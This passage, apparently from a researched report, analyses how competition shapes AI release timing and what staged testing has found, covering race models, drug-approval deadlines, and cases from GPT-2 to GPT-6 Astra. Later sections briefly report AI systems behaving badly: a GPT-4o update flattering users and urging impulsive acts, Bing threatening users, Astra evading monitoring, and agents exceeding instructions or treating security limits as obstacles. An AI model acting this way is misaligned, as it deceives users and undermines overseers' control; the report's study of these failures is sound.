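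Qi says that quality is certain to rise if companies can keep improving their models during the wait. But companies could also announce sooner. With a three-month wait, a company could announce after about seven weeks, keep working, and release at 0.38 years as if there were no rule. The wait would have to be longer than 0.38 years to change anything. A regulator who wanted a waiting period to work would need to start it at an event that companies can't bring forward as easily as an announcement.

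Qi accepts that a delay might be worthwhile if reviewers used it to separate good models from bad ones. Staged testing is that kind of delay, so the preprint is a warning about waiting periods without such review and gives little reason to oppose testing.

The argument for standards is stronger, but it requires someone to measure quality. Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to agree on technical standards for its AI law, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may only delay release. Companies might also release their systems earlier in countries that have no standard.

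### Weaknesses in Qi's model

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi calls it "preliminary and incomplete". Its main safety assumption is that better models do less harm. This is reasonable for some accidents, such as false medical advice, which a developer can make rarer with more work, but it is false for misuse. A more capable Heron may be more useful to someone who wants to make a virus, so another year of development could make its release more dangerous unless the developer spent the year on safeguards.

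Qi also says that both companies release at the same moment, but the calculation behind the date of 0.38 years assumes that the second company will wait until 2.40 years. If both released at 0.38, they would split the market and earn about 0.15 each, so either would do better to wait and earn 0.21. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) confirm in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* that two firms in this kind of race never invest together. With three or more firms, two or more may invest together if a later place in the order reduces a firm's profit only slightly.

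This affects Qi's evidence, because the preprint treats a cluster of AI launches in November 2025 as a striking confirmation of the theory. A race among several companies could produce such a cluster, but Qi's two-company race should have kept the launches apart. The policy figures change too. Qi puts the value to society of an unregulated race at −0.59, against 0.71 under the best standard. If the second company waits as it should, the same formula gives about 0.06 for the race. Competition still does a lot of damage in the example, but about half as much as Qi reports.

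Another weakness is that customers in the model hardly care about quality. The first company keeps 70% of the market with a product of quality 0.32 even after its rival releases one of quality 0.91. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) studies two firms whose profits depend on the quality gap between their products. In some cases the firms still race. In others, one firm enters early with a basic product while the other keeps improving its own, and the later firm earns more. In the paper's main example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they will pay for quality, so managers in such a market would be wrong to fear coming second.

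Uncertain demand can also slow a race. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, a study of two firms in a growing market, finds that when demand is volatile enough, both firms wait and then invest at the date that is best for society. The option value of waiting, given earlier as a reason to test a model before an irreversible release, can then outweigh the wish to be first.

### Racing by cutting safety

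*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models competing teams that choose how careful to be, whereas Qi's companies choose only a release date. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins the race. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

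Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The other team therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake it.

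With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If each team thinks the other's success would be half as good as its own (*e* = 0.5), the leader chooses a safety of 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If the teams know they are level, they choose a safety of zero. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

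A lead over rivals gives a developer time to be cautious, but whether a small lead is enough depends on what those rivals can do. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with a tiny head start can sometimes drive its rivals out of the race, depending on whether they can leapfrog it. A developer whose rivals could overtake it with one good idea has less freedom to stop and test.

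All of this is theory, and in the race model each team has only one chance to build one decisive AI. A company that releases a faulty AI this year will still want customers to trust it next year, so it has a reason to be cautious that the teams in the race model lack.

### What hurry does to quality

These models assume that rushing makes work worse. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested this in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), a study of structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the shapes of proteins. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality, and estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

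Because important proteins might be harder to work with, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a structure's promise and its poor quality was weaker, which suggests that the race itself caused part of the difference in quality.

In a companion study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured what scientists lose when another team publishes the same structure first. The losing paper got about a fifth fewer citations. The structural biologists they surveyed overestimated the harm of being beaten. A similar mistake in a company would help to distinguish fear from calculation. The biologists may simply not have known the figures, so their mistake doesn't prove they were afraid, but it does mean that some of them were probably hurrying more than their careers required.

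Deadlines can hurry a decision even when there is no rival, as drug approvals show. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines for reviewing new drugs, which it accepted in return for fees from drug companies. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's strongest safety warning.

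Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so the first figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the underlying data in a letter to the journal. And difficult drugs may take longer to review, so more of them would be close to the deadline whether or not anyone rushed.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, examines approvals around dates that have nothing to do with a particular drug. They found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and just before major national holidays. Drugs from these surges later had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. The researchers think officials were trying to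 finish outstanding work before these dates. These officials had no market share to defend, so an AI company with no serious rival could make the same mistake if its managers had promised a launch by the end of the year.

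## Competitive pressure in AI companies' release decisions

Outsiders rarely see the internal documents that would show why an AI company chose a release date. They mostly rely on what companies publish about themselves and what employees tell reporters, often anonymously. Lawsuits add some detail, but a plaintiff's claim is only an allegation until a court has tested it.

### The chatbots of 2022 and 2023

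According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement Anthropic published in March 2023, the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but chose not to release it because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. It used the model for safety research and began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is Anthropic's own account, written afterwards, but it is consistent with the dates.

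OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported the following February that some OpenAI executives had feared a rival would release a chatbot before their next model, GPT-4, was ready, and had also wanted feedback from users. Staff therefore updated an older model and launched it about two weeks later. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, who spoke to people at the company, reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI had heard rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic. If so, Claude helped to start the race to release chatbots even though Anthropic was holding back its release.

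It isn't clear whether OpenAI skipped any tests. Customers were already using similar models through its API, and the company had believed in learning from early release since before ChatGPT. It also spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after training it, before releasing it in March 2023, so it doesn't seem to have simply rushed out whatever it had.

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch and 100 million by January, according to Hypergrid Business (2023). Google responded by declaring a "code red", an internal emergency, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. Until then, Google had largely withheld its own conversational model, LaMDA, from the public, partly to protect its reputation.

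On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March. Bloomberg, which had seen internal documents, reported in April that one employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. It also reported that the executive in charge of Google's AI principles had overruled her team's judgement that Bard wasn't ready. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

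Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly acknowledged the rivalry at the Bing launch, telling the audience that "the race starts today". Microsoft gave access to people on a waiting list, and within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a reporter that it loved him. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns. In March it confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4, so members of the public had been using the model for five weeks before OpenAI released it as GPT-4.

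The New York Times later reported an internal email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it a "fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He thought that the first company to launch a product could win for the long term, and that a lead of only weeks was sometimes enough. The email is one of the few internal documents that explain why managers thought speed mattered so much. The advantage turned out to be small for Bing, whose share of the worldwide search market had risen by less than one percentage point by the end of 2023, according to the analytics company StatCounter.

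### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The newspaper's sources were mostly unnamed, but a member of the testing team confirmed that the schedule had been tight and said it wasn't the best way to work. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

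According to OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers tried versions of the model between early March and late June, so some testing started two months before the launch and continued after it. OpenAI also postponed the new voice feature to do more safety work, then gave it to a small group of users in late July. The one-week limit seems to have applied to the tests for catastrophic risks, which a developer would most want to finish before a general release. Those tests provide little evidence about the excessive flattery that users noticed in 2025, because it followed a later update.

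The claim that Google caused the hurry comes from a lawsuit. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch forward to beat Google by one day, and that this cut months of planned safety tests to a week. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death when it answered the complaint in November 2025, and no court had ruled on the allegation by then. The launch date is consistent with the allegation, but OpenAI might also have picked that day for publicity without shortening any tests to meet it.

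Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned the week GPT-4o launched and complained that safety had become a lower priority. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces the company's reply, in which Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they didn't know when future systems would be safe enough to release, "and it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Two months later, the Post's report suggested that the company had put GPT-4o's release date ahead of safety.

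### OpenAI's code red

In December 2025 OpenAI declared its own code red. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten GPT-5 on important benchmarks, and the Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users. According to *AI Roundup 147*, Altman postponed work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, moved staff to ChatGPT and introduced daily calls to speed up improvements.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came out that week. There is good evidence that competition changed OpenAI's priorities, but no public evidence that the company cut safety tests to respond to Google. The code red also delayed several products, because engineers were improving ChatGPT instead of working on them.

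While Google was putting pressure on OpenAI, it held back Gemini 3 Deep Think, a stronger version of its model, for safety evaluations before releasing it to paying subscribers.

Amodei said that Anthropic had felt no need for a code red. Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025) reports him explaining that Anthropic designed its models for businesses, so it was less exposed to competition for consumers. His explanation suggests that a company's competitive fears depend partly on who its customers are.

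### A pledge that depends on the lead

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its 2023 promise to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Under the new policy, it will delay a model that poses a catastrophic risk "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (Axios, quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models, and that promises by one company alone no longer made sense if its competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

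This is the earlier objection that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway. A footnote in the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. The 2026 version made the company's lead over its rivals a general condition for delaying.

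OpenAI has a similar exception. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the danger.

Both policies resemble the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Neither looks much like fear of missing out, since the companies explained their reasoning and OpenAI set conditions for using its exception. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is "significant", and managers who fear a rival are likely to underestimate their lead.

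### Spending for fear of falling behind

Executives talk more freely about falling behind when they discuss spending. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little in AI was a far greater risk than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk. Amodei complained that some companies were "going YOLO", or spending recklessly.

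Not all of these remarks are signs of fear. Pichai pointed out that Google could use spare computing equipment for other purposes, which is a sensible reason to risk buying too much. A dangerous model released too early has no comparable second use.

A 2025 survey by IBM's research institute provides better evidence. Of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood what value these would bring. That comes close to the definition of fear of missing out. However, most of them run companies that buy AI rather than develop it, and IBM sells AI, so it has an interest in the subject. The finding is also about investments, which a company can often reduce the following year.

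### The delays of 2026

Fear of missing out does not always control release dates. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The delay began in the same month that the company weakened its pledge. Because Anthropic believed it was several months ahead, it could not have used even the weaker pledge to justify hurrying.

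On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that they asked the American government for a way to slow AI down if necessary. The letter shows that many people in the industry were worried about how fast it was moving, but the signatories don't set release dates.

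Three weeks later Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the leading companies to racing drivers under a yellow flag, when everyone must slow down and nobody may overtake. Siegler admitted the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. The White House was also planning to vet frontier models before wide release, so some companies may have been waiting for the rules rather than acting out of caution.

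OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, the same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI gives no figure. The company also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. The timing of the pause in training was relatively good, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month to a strong response from businesses.

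On 30 November Anthropic announced or confirmed several delays, which some news reports ran together:

- It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, although smaller research projects are continuing, as IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* notes.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which has pushed back some launches.
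- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.
- It began an experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build more capable ones.

The hold on general release is the closest of these to staged testing, because it depends on the classifiers reaching a standard rather than on a date. Amodei said the training delay wasn't a response to any incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic gives up some product development by assigning engineers to this work.

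Caution can also bring a company business. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that competition also pushes companies to lower their standards.

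Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, so investors didn't seem to mind the delay. But the rise can't show how much they valued the delay, because funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that same day, according to the software blog Tech Trenches.

### Products that kept shipping

Tech Trenches argues in the most detail against taking these delays at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts research on safety, security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people want), and the company decides which projects count. Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone checks the wait or publishes a record of what the new model does during it.

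But the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. In its October share prospectus, the company had told investors about a training delay of more than a month. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay by the chief executive because a false statement in it would carry legal risk, but outsiders still can't use it to check the dates.

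Anthropic has invited outside evaluators into the company, which could eventually solve this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but says AI companies are not giving evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also thinks that although Anthropic encourages rivals to be more careful by trying to lead on safety, this benefit is outweighed by the harm of trying to lead on capability, which encourages them to go faster.

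Others doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all. In June, when the company suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. On 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

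These releases are consistent with the hold announced on 30 November. A company can update the models it already sells while keeping a stronger one back, and Amodei said only that the hold was recent. But the releases meant that customers saw little interruption. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, it could stop all work for six weeks and still do in a year what used to take about 21 months.

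Direct evidence links competitive pressure to at least one release decision. On 19 September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra before Anthropic's stock market launch. The model may have been Opus 5.5, which came out three days later. Mint's *Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO* adds that the company was assessing the model's safety. In one dataset, Astra had about 13% of business spending on AI, compared with 8% for Claude Fable, and some investors were reconsidering Anthropic's position.

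Rivals also kept releasing models. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 in September, while the big American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12, according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. The American count includes variants and updates, so it overstates the number of new frontier models. A DeepSeek engineer quoted in NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* rejected Amodei's call to slow down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His worry about who would control AI if others held back is different from a fear of being late to market.

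### Fear or calculation

Competition clearly affected when companies released their chatbots in 2022 and 2023. The best example is Google, which already had a conversational model but was reluctant to release it until ChatGPT came out. Even a calm manager might have hurried then, because Google earned most of its money from search advertising and a popular chatbot could have taken search users away. The hasty announcement of Bard looks more like fear, because a few more days would have given Google time to check its advertisement.

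The same test can be applied to GPT-4o. Suppose the Raine family is right that OpenAI gave up months of tests to launch one day before Google. Fear of missing out would then be a good explanation, because a day's lead seems unlikely to bring in enough customers to justify losing those tests, unless the managers cared very little about what the tests might find. If OpenAI had always planned a short round of tests and chose the date for publicity, ordinary marketing would explain the launch just as well.

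Commercial calculation better explains the change to Anthropic's pledge and the code red, when OpenAI moved staff to its main product after a rival's product improved. It can also explain much of the caution in 2026. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to avoid a scandal. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their companies' strongest models are safe to release, which would give both companies reason to reassure them.

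Managers may still be overestimating what they lose by coming second, which would be a sign of fear. Anthropic let OpenAI go first in 2022, yet by July 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI. Investors told Reuters that large businesses are slow to change suppliers, and they expected the leading AI companies to keep overtaking one another. If they are right, an AI company with established business customers can usually release a few months late without losing much. A company that depends on individual developers has more to lose from a delay, since those customers can switch quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between models, spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's within weeks of Astra's launch.

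No public document shows a company estimating how many customers it would lose by delaying a release and then using that estimate to choose the date. Without such a document, the evidence that rivalry hurries releases is much stronger than the evidence that fear does. Anthropic's decision in January could be a useful test. If a rival launches a much stronger model before then, and Anthropic starts training without showing that its safety work is finished, it will be harder to believe that Anthropic's own safety standard set the date.

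## What staged testing of AI models has found and missed

Resisting the pressure to hurry protects people only if a company's tests find something. Premise 2 of the argument from precaution was that staged testing would catch or reduce a worthwhile part of the harm, and the calculations about waiting used *d* for the chance that tests detect a grave fault. Nobody can work out *d* from the history of AI releases, because few cases are well documented and most of the facts about them come from developers, who have little reason to publicise faults they repaired quietly. Competent criminals have even less reason to publicise their crimes. But six releases between 2019 and 2026 give a fair idea of which faults tests find, and when.

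### GPT-2 in four sizes

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners did in the roughly three months between releases.

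Four outside institutions agreed to study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had it continue a real New York Times article and picked out the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the real newspaper. In a second study, without hand-picking, the two largest versions differed less in credibility than the 355-million and 774-million versions did. This suggested that releasing the full model would add less danger than releasing the 774-million version had.

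Terrorism specialists at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. The altered models wrote text that fitted each ideology, and an existing detection program was much worse at recognising their text than the original model's. Researchers at the universities of Oregon and Texas were still studying GPT-2's biases and how to detect its text when the full version came out.

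OpenAI also worked on detecting text written by the model. A simple detector could tell the smallest version's text from human writing 88% of the time, but the full model's text only 74% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%. By November OpenAI had a better detector, and it published the code. This detector was right about 95% of the time, though it did worse on short texts. The delay therefore gave OpenAI time to develop a partial remedy for the harm it feared.

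OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but none who had written working code, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the talk. The people involved had little technical skill. The monitoring was good evidence about attackers like them but weak evidence about skilled criminals and governments, who don't usually plan in public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

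Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to researchers. In August, a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that this was feasible. For the last three months of its staged release, OpenAI was therefore withholding something that a determined person could get elsewhere. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work for GPT-2.

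Nothing OpenAI learned led it to call off a stage of the release. The findings made it more confident about the next stage, but we can't tell what would have made it stop. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and they called for proper frameworks for doing so. This suggests that OpenAI had no fixed standard to apply.

Later judgements of the GPT-2 delay depend on what people think it was for, and OpenAI and Brundage, its former policy lead, disagree about that. The delay looks excessive if it was meant to prevent a flood of fake news, because OpenAI found hardly any misuse. It is easier to defend as practice for later releases, since few people needed the full model in 2019 and waiting did little harm. OpenAI learned that negotiating access with outside researchers is slow and that each extra partner makes a leak more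 likely.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In December 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues published *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The experts thought three would work best: sharing reports of safety incidents, audits by outsiders before release, and risk assessments before release. Four months later, OpenAI put an update through several layers of tests and still released it with a fault that became obvious within days.

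The update was to GPT-4o, by then almost a year old, and it was supposed to make better use of feedback from users, among other things. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company checked its updates in four ways:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks".
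- Safety tests looked mostly for help that the model might give a malicious user, but also covered its answers to questions about subjects such as suicide.
- A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version gave good results, and users in the trial seemed to like it, but some of the company's own expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. Its managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague warning and released the new version.

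OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

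The software developer Simon Willison wrote, on the day in May that OpenAI published its account, that the company's "biggest miss" was trusting automated tests and the user trial over its expert testers (Willison, 2025). OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong call.

A deeper flaw than the managers' choice was that OpenAI judged the update in the trial by the same sort of user feedback it had used in training. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A trial with a hundred times as many users would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

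In the earlier example, a trial with 5,000 users was almost certain to include someone who met a fault that affects one user in 1,000, but somebody would still have had to recognise the fault. GPT-4o's flattery was common, yet it registered as a success in the trial. OpenAI also said that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, and that the changes may have done the damage only in combination.

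People who favour quick release can fairly point out that wide use revealed the problem in two days, and that OpenAI could undo the update because it ran the model as a service. People who favour staging can answer that the company's own testers had already noticed something, so spending another week on their concerns would have been a small delay. OpenAI's reforms mostly support the second view. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the figures look good, and to sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. Restoring the old version did not help people who had already acted on bad advice, and OpenAI's account does not include a figure for how many did.

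### Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's tests led it to decide against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. The reason was a large jump in the model's capabilities, according to the technical report quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released*. The main worry was its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic instead gave access to more than 40 organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports. Under Project Glasswing, these partners could look for and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

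Anthropic expected the head start to be temporary. Logan Graham, who runs the company's tests for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other developers would release comparable models in six to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public just under five months later, and Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to paying customers after a little more than six. If those models are comparable, Graham's shortest estimate was about right. But both companies restricted public use of them for cybersecurity, so attackers may have gained less than the dates suggest. Anthropic ended its own hold sooner, in June by Amodei's account, which would have given the partners a head start of about two months.

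Whether two months was enough depends on how fast customers installed the repairs, which can take hospitals and factories far longer than software companies. If a partner found 100 flaws in April and got repairs to half its customers by June, the other half would be no safer.

An accidental data leak revealed the existence of Mythos before its limited release began. Nolan (2026) reported the leak on 26 March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic then accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leaks exposed documents and code but not the weights of Mythos, so they didn't allow anyone to run the model. Still, a limited release protects people only while the developer can keep the weights to itself, and two accidental leaks in about two weeks reflect poorly on Anthropic's security.

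The leaked drafts also contain a practical reason for limiting access. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*, they describe the model as very expensive to run, and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. A company short of computing power would have to limit the number of customers even if the model were harmless.

Sceptics suspected a publicity stunt to attract investors, according to AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’*. Gizmodo recalls that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release when three of Anthropic's founders worked there. The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because in 2019 OpenAI feared a misuse that it hardly ever found, whereas by 2026 models had repeatedly shown that they could break into real systems. Anthropic may well have had several motives, but whichever mattered most,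 attackers did not get the model.

### GPT-6 Astra and the update that failed

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that threshold for cybersecurity. It said it would still release the model broadly, but would at first limit the most powerful cyber functions to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra two days later.

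Tests delayed this release by several weeks and led OpenAI to withhold the functions that worried it most. Restricting functions also inconveniences customers less than restricting who can use the model, because a customer who wants help with a contract loses nothing. But the model everyone uses still has the ability, so the public's safety depends on refusals and filters that somebody may find a way around. With Mythos Preview, an attacker would first have needed an account at one of the chosen organisations.

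Restricting what customers may ask Astra for also did nothing about the model's ability to avoid monitoring. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra is better at this than earlier models, which makes it harder for people to know what the model is doing and matters for the risk of losing control of it.

While OpenAI was deciding about Astra, it was also rewriting the framework that contains the threshold. This was sensible, because most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. But outsiders will find it hard to check a decision if the company changes the standard for it at about the same time.

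OpenAI made a stricter decision next, announcing on 28 September that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, an update, because its researchers had raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI called the decision a delay, though some accounts describe the release as cancelled.

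Persistence is a hard fault to remove because customers want it. An agent that gives up at the first error message is useless for long jobs. But too much persistence may lead an agent to treat a security restriction as one more error to get around. Filtering users' requests can't fix this, because the request itself may be harmless.

Of the six cases, this one best supports premise 2. The problem appeared inside the company, the staff who noticed it spoke up, and the release stopped. OpenAI's habits seem to have improved since April 2025, when it let encouraging figures outweigh its testers' unease. The timing also made caution easier. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and its president was due at the White House the next day. Releasing a model with the same weakness that week would have been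 hard to explain.

GPT-6.1 Astra and the flattering version of GPT-4o were both updates to models the public already had. Both presumably looked like the small steps that iterative deployment relies on, yet each behaved in a new way that months of public use of the earlier version couldn't have revealed. OpenAI drew this lesson in 2025, when it wrote that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

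### Two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon

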